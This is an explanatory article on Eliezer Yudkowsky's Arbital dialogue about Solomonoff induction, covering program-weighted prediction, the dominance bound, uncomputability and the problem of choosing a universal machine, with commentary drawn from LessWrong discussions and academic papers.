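# Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction

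## The dialogue and the prediction rule it teaches

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting the next item in any sequence of data. It averages the forecasts of all possible computer programs, giving longer programs less weight. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. It offers an answer to the old question in philosophy and statistics of how strongly a reasoner should believe each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. No computer can carry out the rule, so people study it as an ideal.

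In December 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published *Solomonoff induction*, a long dialogue that teaches the rule and debates its value. It appeared on Arbital, a wiki-style website of explanations for which he wrote much of his material on the safety of advanced AI. Nearly all of the dialogue is between Blaine, an enthusiast for Solomonoff induction, and Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of it and doubts most of what Blaine promises. A third character, "Eliezer", whispers occasional asides and joins the conversation at the end.

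Yudkowsky had asked Rob Bensinger to tidy up and repost his Arbital writing, and Bensinger posted the dialogue on the forum LessWrong on 4 March 2021 as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021). The repost has seven parts: unbounded analysis, sequences, hypotheses, simplicity, the choice of universal Turing machine, the reasons for measuring simplicity by program length, and limitations. Its wording differs little from the 2015 version except at the end. The Arbital version ended with the promise of a sequel about AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to form its beliefs, while the LessWrong version says only that Yudkowsky might write a continuation someday.

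### From a number puzzle to a lifetime of sense data

Blaine begins by asking Ashley to continue the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. Ashley answers 47, having noticed that each number is the sum of the two before it. This is an easy example of sequence prediction. Ashley doubts that it has much to do with knowledge of the real world, because a person who goes outside at dawn sees a golden ball on the horizon, not the digit 1.

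Blaine replies by making the sequence enormous. He imagines a robot with a webcam that records 1920 × 1080 pixels, with 32 bits of colour per pixel, at 60 frames a second. Each frame is a number about 66 million bits long, and the stream runs at about 4 billion bits a second. Predicting what the robot will see when it rolls out to watch the sunrise means predicting the next numbers in that stream.

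Dust and quantum noise make it impossible to predict the next frame exactly, so a prediction has to assign a probability to every possible frame. This takes a table of 2 to the power of 66 million probabilities that add up to 1. Ashley struggles to keep in mind what such a table means. Blaine compares it to a table of 26 probabilities, one for each letter of the alphabet. If the last three are large and most of the others are small, the table expresses the belief that the next letter will come near the end of the alphabet. Similarly, the table of frames would give high probability to those in which a box flashes the number a viewer expects, and very low but nonzero probability to those in which a glow-in-the-dark unicorn replaces the box.

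The dialogue also turns questions that look nothing like sequences into sequence prediction. Ashley remembers a crackpot website that set the prior probability of a Canadian invasion of the United States at about 10%, and asks whether Solomonoff induction can show that its author made a mathematical error. Ashley first pictures a list of years, nearly all zeros except around 1812. Blaine says this is far too little data. The right sequence is everything that Ashley's senses have ever delivered, starting in the womb, as raw nerve signals. The question is then how probable it is, given that record, that the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years) will include visual data that encode a news page with the headline "CANADA INVADES USA".

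The rule gives a definite number for this question once someone has chosen a universal machine, which can run every program and sets the language they are written in. Nobody can calculate the number, and Blaine warns Ashley not to expect to settle disputes by calculation.

Ashley also wonders whether a predictor might do better by forgetting most of this data, as brains do. Blaine agrees that this makes sense for a reasoner with limited computing power. With unlimited power, extra data cannot make predictions worse on average, because the reasoner could always ignore it.

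### Hypotheses as programs

Ashley guesses that a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that prints a sequence. Blaine says one version works that way, but prefers another, in which a hypothesis is a program that assigns probabilities. Such a program takes the bits seen so far as input and outputs the probability that the next bit is 1, as a fraction. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each bit in a sequence gives its probability for the whole sequence. The fair-coin program outputs 1/2 every time, so it gives heads-tails-tails-tails-heads a probability of 1/32.

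Blaine's main example is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. After M ones and N zeros, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Thomas Bayes had studied the problem in the 1750s with billiard balls. One ball rolls to a random place on the table, and later balls stop to its left or right. After four lefts and one right, the formula gives a probability of 5/7 for another left. Ashley reaches the same figure by counting. The first ball is fifth in a row of six, and a seventh ball is equally likely to land in any of seven positions in the row, five of which are to the left of the first ball. A program that applies the rule to bits gives probability 1/2 to a first 0 and 2/3 to a second 0 after it, so the sequence 00 has probability 1/3, while 01 has 1/6.

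A different program suits a barrel that starts with ten white and ten green balls. After M white and N green balls have come out, the next is white with probability (10 − M) / (20 − M − N). Each white ball therefore makes another white one less likely, the opposite of its effect under Laplace's rule.

Blaine concludes from this that there is no sharp line between rules for predicting the world and rules by which the world runs. Ashley says that is plain wrong, because a map is not its territory. Blaine then makes a weaker claim, that each good way of predicting corresponds to the worlds in which it works, and Ashley answers with a drawn-out "maybe".

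### Weighing the programs

Ashley tests three hypotheses about the barrel against two observations, a green ball and then a white one, to see what else the rule needs. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds of each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to the data. Ashley picks prior odds of 3:2:1 for the example.

| Hypothesis | Probability of green, then white | Prior odds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
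| Unknown mix of colours (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Ten white and ten green balls | 10/20 × 10/19 ≈ 0.26 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Colours strictly alternate | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |

In both published versions of the dialogue, the middle row has 10/20 × 9/19, which is the probability of drawing two green balls. The second factor should be 10/19, because ten of the nineteen balls left after a green one is drawn are white. Both products round to the 1/4 that Ashley uses, so the posterior odds are still about 1:1:1.

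Ashley still feels that Laplace's rule is the wiser answer, although it gave the data the lowest probability of the three. Blaine replies that this feeling comes from experience with real barrels, and that for a new mind that has seen nothing but two bits, "the bits alternate" is no less reasonable than "the bits have some unknown frequency". Ashley concedes the point but presses the larger objection that the 3:2:1 odds were invented, and asks where prior odds should come from.

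Pushed to make up a simple rule, Ashley supplies the one that Blaine is waiting for. A program's weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits. There are 32 possible five-bit programs, so each gets 1/32. If Laplace's rule took 16 bits to write, its weight would be 1/65,536. These weights are the Solomonoff prior. Blaine then applies them to every program at once:

Sol(s₁…sₙ) = Σₚ 2^(−length(p)) × p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁…sₙ₋₁)

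Here s₁…sₙ are the n bits seen so far, and Σₚ stands for a sum over every valid program p. The factor p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that p gives to the second bit after reading the first, and the later factors work alike. Each factor equals the fraction that p outputs if the bit turned out to be 1, and one minus that fraction if it turned out to be 0. If p never finishes its computation, the factor is zero. A prediction comes from comparing the two ways in which the data could go on:

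P(next bit is 1) = Sol(s₁…sₙ1) / (Sol(s₁…sₙ1) + Sol(s₁…sₙ0))

The final 1 or 0 inside the brackets is the next bit, appended to the data.

A program that never finishes contributes nothing to either continuation, so the totals for the two continuations can add up to less than the total for the data before them. A commenter on Arbital asked Yudkowsky to explain this effect. Mathematicians call an assignment of probabilities with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. The division in the second formula makes the two predictions add up to 1.

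Ashley then raises a more serious problem, which is that the weights don't add up to 1. Taken literally, the rule gives 1/2 to the program "0", 1/2 to the program "1" and 1/4 to the program "01", and these three alone total 1.25. The weights of all programs of any one length add up to 1, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. Ashley suggests sharing 1/2 among the one-bit programs, 1/4 among the two-bit programs and so on, and notes that this is an added assumption.

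Blaine gives the usual fix, a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. If 0111 is valid, 01110 is not. When a fair coin toss chooses each bit, the tosses begin with a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L). No sequence of tosses can begin with two different valid programs, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most 1. This also settles Ashley's other worry, that the sum over infinitely many programs might depend on the order of addition, because positive numbers with a finite total have the same total in any order.

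### The dominance bound

Early on, Blaine says that theorems show Solomonoff induction predicts far better than Ashley or Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians. The dialogue contains no written-out proof, but the central theorem can be proved in two lines. Let p be any program in the sum, and let p(s) be the probability it assigns to the whole sequence s.

Sol(s) ≥ 2^(−length(p)) × p(s)

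−log₂ Sol(s) ≤ −log₂ p(s) + length(p)

The first line holds because Sol(s) is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the right-hand side is one of them. This inequality is called dominance. The second line takes minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides, which turns probabilities into log loss. A predictor loses 1 bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, and 2 bits if it gave 1/4. Losses add up along a sequence because probabilities multiply. So the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of p by at most the length of p.

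Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the bound for a mixture with any starting weights. The mixture's loss exceeds the program's by at most minus the logarithm of the program's starting weight. The bound holds on every sequence, however long, and requires no assumption about where the data come from. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 can only reduce the mixture's loss.

Blaine calls the excess "bits of error" and sometimes speaks of a bounded number of errors, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a count of wrong guesses. If p gives probability 1 to the bit that comes next, the excess grows by one bit when the mixture gave that bit 1/2, and by about 0.015 of a bit when the mixture gave it 0.99. A bound of 100 bits therefore allows 100 predictions of the first kind or nearly 7,000 of the second. On tosses of a fair coin, every predictor, including the mixture,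 will keep guessing wrong half the time forever, and the bound limits only what the mixture loses beyond p. In the special case where p is always certain and always right, the bound does limit a count, since the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most length(p) times.

Blaine applies the bound to a baby. Ashley has pointed out that some knowledge does not come through the senses, since chimpanzees learn to fear snakes faster than arbitrary shapes. Blaine treats this inborn wiring as a program. Human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, and they settle on 75 megabytes for the part that wires the brain. So over any stretch of data, the baby's predictions can beat the mixture's by at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits.

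Blaine adds that a single second of webcam footage is enough for the mixture to predict nearly all of the next frame's pixels as well as a baby would. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it limits the total excess loss but not when the losses occur. An hour of footage contains about 450 billion pixels, so the excess averages little more than a thousandth of a bit per pixel over that hour, but the proof does not rule out a burst of large excess losses in the fiftieth minute. The running excess also shrinks whenever the mixture predicts better than the baby, so Blaine is wrong to say that bits of excess are "spent permanently".

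Ashley objects that nobody knows how Tao's mind works, so no formula could reproduce his abilities. Blaine replies that he doesn't need to know, because the sum runs over all programs, and one of them simulates Tao in a room, studying the data. In *Solomonoff induction*, a shorter page on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) makes the same point with an exact copy of the reader, which starts with a very low weight because it is so complex. If the simulated Tao takes a petabyte to specify, Blaine says the formula will do worse than Tao by at most a quadrillion bits of error. A petabyte is eight quadrillion bits, roughly what the webcam delivers in 23 days. Blaine expects the real deficit to be far smaller, because a much shorter program might describe a universe with simple physics in which a vast civilization arises and makes the predictions, though how to extract them is "not obvious".

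The argument assumes that a computer can simulate Tao and that the simulation outputs probabilities. Even if both are true, dominance over the Tao program shows only that the mixture will never do much worse than Tao. The mixture does better only if some other program in it predicts the data better than Tao by more bits than that program's length. Such a program exists for many sequences, but Blaine's "way better" does not hold for every sequence.

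### Programs that print and programs that predict

Blaine cannot answer when Ashley asks why it should make no difference whether the sum runs over programs that print the observed data or over programs that give the data a high probability, "especially since Turing machines don't include a randomness source". Blaine has heard that both versions give the same answers but cannot see why, unless some added assumption is missing.

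A reader's comment beneath the dialogue on Arbital gives the core of an explanation. Adding a small, fixed amount of code to a program P that outputs probabilities turns it into a decompressor, P′, which reads a string of bits b and uses P's probabilities to unpack b into data. P′ together with a particular b is a deterministic program that prints one sequence. The better P predicts a sequence, the shorter the b that encodes it. If P gives the data a probability of 2^(−k), b needs about k bits. Noise in the data therefore lowers the probability that a predicting program assigns to it and makes a printing program longer by a corresponding number of bits.

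For example, suppose P gives probability 3/4 to a 1. Let P′ print 1 if b begins with 0 or 10, and print 0 if b begins with 11. The strings 0 and 10 have weights 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to P's 3/4. The string 11 has weight 1/4, which is P's probability for a 0. Longer strings split the probability for later bits in the same way. P′ needs no source of randomness, because adding up over every possible b replaces the random draws.

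*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the same picture using a universal machine that runs random code. This amounts to picking a universe at random, which may itself involve chance, and then drawing data from it. The first stretch of random code selects what the Arbital comment calls P, and the rest serves as b.

Blaine was right to suspect an added assumption about the machine. The printing version makes no predictions if its programs print something and halt. As Machine Learning Subwiki's *Variants of Solomonoff induction* explains, a program that halts after printing x cannot also halt after printing x and one more bit. The printing version therefore uses monotone machines, which read their input as a stream, print output as they go, and never change what they have already printed. The weight of a sequence is the sum of 2^(−length) over the inputs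 that are just long enough to make the machine print it. Only the code for P has to be prefix-free, so that the machine can tell where P ends, and the string b can continue for as long as the data do.

Converting back from printing to predicting needs a second assumption. When a monotone machine is fed random bits, the share of inputs that lead to each output gives a probability for that output. But some inputs make the machine stop printing forever, and no general method can tell whether a machine will never print again or is just slow. In general, a computation can only approximate these probabilities from below, whereas each of Blaine's programs outputs an exact fraction. The matching mixture therefore has to include the wider class of hypotheses whose probabilities can be approximated from below. Sterkenburg states that the priors that come from feeding random input to universal monotone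 machines are exactly the mixtures over this wider class that have computable weights.

The printing and predicting families contain the same predictors, but the printing and predicting versions on a given machine need not match. An exact match may require different weights or a different machine. Any two fixed versions are still equivalent "up to multiplicative constants" (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*), meaning that each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. This constant factor adds at most a fixed number of bits to the log loss over the whole future, so the dominance bound still holds with a somewhat larger allowance. What Blaine had heard is therefore correct for total performance, but two versions can keep giving different probabilities for the next bit. Sterkenburg notes that for any two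 predictors in this family, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

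## What an answer that needs unlimited computation is worth

No computer can carry out the sum that Blaine teaches, so he opens the dialogue with a story about chess to explain why anyone should care about the sum.

### Blaine's argument from chess

The Mechanical Turk was a supposed chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, so the Turk had to have a hidden operator. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on a large enough computer. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later. Ashley points out that the win took new ideas as well as faster hardware.

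Blaine argues that Poe misunderstood what kind of work chess requires, which was a deeper problem than a shortage of gears. Shannon understood that work long before any machine could do it well. From these two cases, Blaine concludes that people remain confused about a problem until they can state a program that would solve it with unlimited computing power. Until 1964, he says, people were as confused about how to form accurate beliefs from raw data as Poe was about chess. That year, Solomonoff stated a short program for it.

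Ashley partly agrees, and would learn something from a short program that would "do good epistemology" on an infinitely fast computer. But Ashley objects that the task is "not crisply specified", and that any crackpot can say his system would be intelligent on a computer too large to build. Blaine can answer the second complaint with the dominance bound, because a theorem about a method's performance doesn't depend on anyone running it. He also says that an unbounded solution does not reduce the rest of the work to "mere lowly efficiency".

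### What Poe and Shannon wrote

Blaine summarizes Poe's main argument fairly. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe contrasts the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argues that a mechanism can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would disrupt them. Blaine's date of 1833 is wrong. The essay was first printed in April 1836, according to the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore's page on it, which also mentions an early editor's unsupported note that Poe wrote it in 1835.

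Blaine leaves out another of Poe's arguments, which is that the Turk sometimes lost and a true machine would always win. In the Southern Literary Messenger, where the essay first appeared, Poe reasons that once someone had found the principle by which a machine could play, extending that principle would let it win every game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, identifies this step as a non sequitur. Poe is close to the truth about the principle, since perfect play is easy to describe, but he ignores how much computation it takes. A careless reader of Blaine's argument could make the same mistake.

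Shannon's perfect player looks at every possible move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards to find which moves force a win or a draw. The fifty-move rule ensures that every game ends. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves by each side, there are some 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon says the first move would take over 10^90 years (his figures give about 10^106).

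He credits the theorem that every position is a win for one side or a draw to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 work. Most of the paper is about how a program can play a "tolerably good" game. The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on, with adjustments for weak pawns and mobility. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well.

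Shannon also describes a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which forced checkmate with a king and rook however the human moved the opposing king. It was already a counterexample to Poe's claim about the opponent's free choices, and it didn't depend on the idea of unlimited computation. The history therefore supports Blaine less than he suggests, because although Shannon did understand chess better than Poe, the idea of a perfect player was only part of that understanding.

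### A finite problem and an infinite one

Blaine defines a hypercomputer as "an ideal computer that can run any finite computation immediately", which is enough for perfect chess. Solomonoff induction needs more, because its sum covers infinitely many programs and assigns zero to any program that never finishes. Such a hypercomputer still cannot determine that a program will run forever. Evaluating the sum takes a stronger hypercomputer that can solve the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it ever stops.

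A commenter called gjm pressed this difference beneath Yudkowsky's LessWrong repost. Shannon refuted Poe with a method that could run on hardware of his own time, and even a Babbage-like contraption searching a couple of moves deep could beat some beginners. A sceptic about mechanized reasoning can reply to Solomonoff that no possible technology could do what he describes, and nobody could say that about chess. gjm divides progress from ignorance to a working method into stages:

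- 0: no idea how to do it
- 1: a method that needs literally infinite computation
- 2: a method that needs a superexponentially huge amount
- 3: a method that would need the whole universe turned into a computer
- 4: a method that needs several orders of magnitude more than anyone has
- 5: a method that runs on realistic resources

gjm suggests that each step may be a comparable advance in understanding. gjm thinks Solomonoff's step, from 0 to 1, is smaller than the one from Poe to Shannon.

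Limiting the length of the programs does not help much. Even at 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible strings, or some 20 billion for every atom in the observable universe. A commenter called NunoSempere objected that the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a catalogue in which people look up number patterns, is a kind of abridged Solomonoff inductor and is useful. The encyclopedia does show that predicting from a list of hypotheses can be useful, but people compiled that list, and Blaine had assured Ashley that Solomonoff induction invents its hypotheses from scratch.

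Another commenter, acgt, thought gjm's scale was too generous, since the prior is uncomputable in the same way as the halting problem. gjm agreed that the prior is uncomputable but said that truly infinite computation would be enough to evaluate it. In a universe with hypercomputers, those machines would be able to solve ordinary halting problems but not to determine which hypercomputations halt.

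John_Maxwell had a different reason to doubt that chess is a typical case. A hypercomputer could sort a list by trying every ordering until it found a sorted one, but this has little in common with any good sorting method. He found Solomonoff induction "cartoonishly wasteful" in the same way. Optimization Process replied that even the wasteful method is a big advance over not knowing how to sort a list at all.

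The reply supports Blaine's modest claim, but it doesn't resolve Ashley's complaint that the task is underspecified. People already agree on what a sorted list or a checkmate is, so they can check that the wasteful program solves the right problem. They have no agreed test for good epistemology, even after someone has written a program for it.

The other half of Blaine's principle, that people without an unbounded solution are confused, is weaker, because a person can understand a question that no program answers. Bunthut says he understands what it means to find the input that gives a bounded function its highest value, yet he knows of no algorithm that does this for every domain. Optimization Process proposed searching through all mathematical expressions for one that provably names the maximum, then conceded that the search might never end.

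### How uncomputable it is

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and build a sequence to defeat it:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far.
2. Write down a next bit to which it gave probability 1/2 or less.
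3. Repeat.

For example, Laplace's rule starts by giving 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, so the first bit can be 0. The rule then assigns probability 2/3 to another 0, so the next bit is 1. The counts are now equal, so the third bit can be 0, and the sequence continues 010101 forever. After 100 bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 103 bits, while the program "alternate" has lost none.

For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit at each step on this sequence, while the program predicts it perfectly. The predictor's excess loss therefore grows without limit, so no computable predictor can satisfy the dominance bound against all programs. This argument doesn't rule out Solomonoff's mixture, but only because the mixture is not computable.

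Mathematicians distinguish degrees of uncomputability, and the mixture's prior and its predictions differ in degree. The prior, Sol(s), can be approximated from below. A computer runs more and more programs for more and more steps, and adds each program's contribution when that program finishes. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, so it is always a lower bound. Nobody knows how far below the true value it is, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still finish.

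A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, which makes it harder to approximate. Suppose the finished programs contribute 0.03 to the continuation with a 1 and 0.01 to the continuation with a 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If a slow program then adds 0.06 to the second total, the estimate falls to 30%. The estimate converges to the right value, but it can rise or fall along the way, and no computable rule gives its error at a given stage.

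Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. Sterkenburg's simpler proof supposes that they can, and uses the approximation to build another hostile sequence. The sequence repeats 1 until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 1/2, which must happen because the mixture would learn the pattern if the 1s continued forever. The next bit is then 0, and the procedure starts again. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the result that it learns every computable sequence.

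Anyone who used the method would have to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument defeats it.

A machine that could answer halting questions would remove the difficulty by checking whether the estimate will ever move more than a thousandth from its current value. This is a halting question, because a program could track the estimate and stop if it moved that far. Once the answer is no, the estimate is within a thousandth of the true prediction.

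### Worlds that contain a hypercomputer

Since Blaine imagines a hypercomputer, a critic may also imagine one inside the world that the method has to predict, such as a box that answers every halting question correctly. No program can compute all of the box's answers, so no hypothesis in the mixture predicts them all. On LessWrong, CronoDAS called this a blind spot, but granted that every computable method shares it and that the known laws of physics don't seem to contain anything uncomputable.

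Giving the predictor its own halting oracle, a device like the box, does not solve the problem. The hypotheses would then have to include programs that use the oracle, and Putnam's construction, run with the same oracle, defeats any predictor computable with it. Sterkenburg notes that the argument repeats at every level of the standard hierarchy of stronger oracles. gjm concluded that in a world where someone could run Solomonoff induction, as in Blaine's thought experiment, the predictor should also include explanations that need infinite computation, which it leaves out.

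Blaine could rightly reply that the dominance bound holds wherever the data come from. Even in a world with such a box, no computable reasoner can beat the mixture by more than a constant number of bits, and that includes humans if human reasoning is computable. The mixture can also use data it cannot predict. If two boxes print the same uncomputable sequence in turn, a short program that treats the first box as a coin and copies its output to predict the second will soon carry most of the mixture's weight.

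Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether that is enough. Dai considers a version of the method built on a richer logical language, and an alien who claims to own a device that can tell whether any statement in that language is true. Alfred Tarski proved that such a language cannot define truth for its own statements, so it cannot describe the device. The method therefore gives the alien's claim a probability of zero, while a person would give it a small positive one.

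Dai adds an argument based on Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase describes a number as having no short description. For any probability distribution P, there is a smallest number to which P gives less than some extremely small probability. That description is short, so a formal version of Occam's razor should give the number a higher probability than P does.

A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description, because nobody can compute the number from it. Dai replied that this was the point, since uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds the number. Another commenter thought such a device would be a reason to redefine "computable".

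These arguments do not refute Blaine's reply, because they are about what to believe and the bound is about predictive loss. Dai allows that the method might be "good enough" for practical purposes without producing correct beliefs. But Blaine offered the method as the way to build an accurate map of reality given unlimited computing power. The bound supports the narrower claim that the method predicts nearly as well as any reasoner with limited computing power.

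### Approximating the ideal

Blaine admits that Solomonoff induction "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is", but defends it as a "gold-standard ideal" for prediction, a phrase Solomonoff also used in 1997. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, the study of norms that real thinkers might approach but cannot meet. The usual way to approximate Solomonoff's ideal is to limit the programs' length and running time. As the limits rise, the predictions tend towards the ideal ones.

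Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation in this sense, because for any such method one can design a universal machine on which it is the only program that runs within the limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method until someone argues for a particular machine.

Every computable approximation also loses the ideal's main attraction, its ability to learn all computable patterns. Two approximations need not converge on the same predictions, and the philosopher Sven Neth used this fact to pose a dilemma for the theory's defenders. Researchers can compare approximations by their log loss on real data, as programmers compare chess programs by playing them against each other, but they would do that even if the ideal didn't exist. Sterkenburg thinks the advice that remains is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends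 thinking hard about the assumptions that any real method has to make.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys versions of Solomonoff induction that count only programs that finish within a set time. These versions can be efficient if there is an efficient way to estimate the length of the shortest fast program that produces the data. But in their most general form, the learning problems are intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography hold.

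A cipher can use a short, fast program to expand a secret key into a long stream of bits. An inductor that tried every such program would soon predict the stream, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient method can tell the stream from coin tosses. Alpha-beta pruning greatly speeds up chess search by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If the conjectures are true, no technique will do the same for the general problem. Goldberg and colleagues expect better prospects for restricted kinds of data, which fits Sterkenburg's advice to choose assumptions deliberately.

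Jameson Quinn, commenting on a post in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo excerpted the dialogue, accepted that with infinite computing power no rational process beats Solomonoff induction combined with choosing the best expected outcome. But he denied that anyone should run the plain version on a finite machine, even one that performed a googolplex of operations per second. He said one would still want to sample hypotheses cleverly, simulate only the parts of a world that matter for the prediction, and divide computing time among methods. He thought these tricks look more like intelligence than the plain version does. He also argued that one program can beat all others in the limit and still lose to them whenever they have the same finite resources.

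A reply called this false. On a computer whose speed was Graham's number, which is far larger than a googolplex, the plain version with a time limit would give practically the same answers as the ideal, because it could include the whole physical universe as one hypothesis. The reply made an exception for worlds containing other agents of similar size. The reply is right about computers that fast, where wasted computation doesn't matter. But on any machine that could exist in this universe, the plain version cannot run even all the 300-bit programs, and a predictor would depend almost entirely on the techniques Quinn lists.

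## The choice of universal machine and the meaning of simplicity

Even with unlimited computing power, no one can calculate the sum without first choosing a universal machine, because that choice determines the language in which program length is measured.

In the dialogue on Arbital, Ashley objects that a suitable choice of machine can give the next observation any probability, so the crackpot from the website can pick one on which Solomonoff induction predicts that Canada will invade. Blaine doesn't dispute this, but says that although no epistemology can stop people from sabotaging their own reasoning, a good one makes it obvious when they are about to. Here, the obvious sign would be a huge, contrived machine. Ashley answers that the crackpot will call his machine simple and produce a "meta" machine that runs it from a short code.

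### The blind machine

Blaine replies with a numerical example in which the data are 101010… and someone who has seen only the first bit decides that every bit has a 99% chance of being 1. Ashley designs a machine to protect this belief. It gives the one-bit code 0 to a program called "blind", which always outputs 0.99, and the code 10 to itself, so that it looks simple by its own standard. Because the machine is universal, it can also run Laplace's rule, which Blaine supposes needs a 200-bit code. Blind therefore starts with odds of about 2^199 to 1 over Laplace's rule.

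On data with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, Laplace's rule soon gives each bit a probability near 1/2. Each 1 then favours blind by a factor of 0.99/0.5, or about 1 bit. Each 0 favours Laplace's rule by 0.5/0.01, or about 5.6 bits. Blind's average loss per symbol is

(log₂ 50 − log₂ 1.98) / 2 ≈ (5.64 − 0.99) / 2 ≈ 2.3 bits

Laplace's rule makes up the 199 bits and takes the lead after roughly 90 symbols. Blaine rounds the loss down to 2 bits per symbol and gets 100 symbols, which take less than two seconds at 60 symbols a second.

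Ashley concludes that a lasting delusion needs both a high prior for the wrong hypothesis and "a blind skepticism of all its alternatives". The universal machine has to give long codes to Laplace's rule, the fair coin and everything else that predicts better than the wrong hypothesis. Ordinary machines need long codes too, because if one of them had a short code, any hypothesis with a short code on that machine would also have a short code on this one.

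Even if the fair coin takes two billion bits, it overtakes blind after about 860 million symbols, which takes less than six months. Switching at that point to a machine on which the fair coin takes a trillion bits would mean changing the prior after seeing the data. A machine that needed a googol bits (10^100) would keep blind ahead for longer than any lifetime. For that case, Blaine falls back on his first reply, that such a machine is "downright embarrassing".

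The example suits Blaine because the blind program makes a testable prediction 60 times a second. The crackpot's claim is harder to refute. Consider a program that matches ordinary physics in every detail until next March and then shows Canada invading. No data from before March can change the odds between this program and ordinary physics. On a familiar machine, the extra instructions lower its prior weight, since naming one second out of the next 300 million takes about 28 bits. On the crackpot's machine, ordinary physics could need the extra instructions instead.

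Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines like this "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. After ten 0s, Solomonoff induction with a natural machine assigns a higher probability to another 0, but with a gruesome machine it may assign a higher probability to a 1. The theory gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

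Blaine concedes that logic alone will not deliver objective priors. Yet in his list of advice near the end of the dialogue, he claims that rationality has "no user-controlled degrees of freedom" in how probable a belief should ideally be, even though the choice of universal machine is such a degree of freedom.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The standard defence is the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

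|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run code for V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

If c is 1,000 bits, the complexities that the two machines assign to a million-bit sequence can differ by at most 0.1 percent of its length. For a 100-bit sequence, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. If someone fixes the two machines and then lets the sequence grow, the complexities per symbol converge. If the sequence is fixed first, the difference between the complexities on two machines chosen afterwards "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio between the probabilities they give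 it.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the theory but accept that every sequence has complexity 1 on some machine. They call this a "philosophical nuisance" and propose to use only natural machines. On their test, a machine is natural if a short program can interpret it on an agreed reference machine. A language in which "print j" produces some enormous hard-coded string fails, because the interpreter has to contain the string. They admit that the test is circular, since the reference machine should itself be natural. Ashley raised the same difficulty with the meta-machine.

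Their other reply is to put a long record of prior knowledge y, perhaps all of scientific knowledge, before the short sequence x and predict what follows yx. They expect the choice of machine to make little difference after so much data. This helps against a bias like blind's, which the record would already have refuted, but not against the program that agrees with all of science until March, because someone who has seen the whole record can still choose a machine that favours that program.

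### Convergence or computability

Another result in favour of the ideal method is that predictors using different machines will almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. This follows from a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because every Solomonoff prior dominates every other. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions together have probability zero under the priors themselves. The theorem gives no bound on how long agreement takes.

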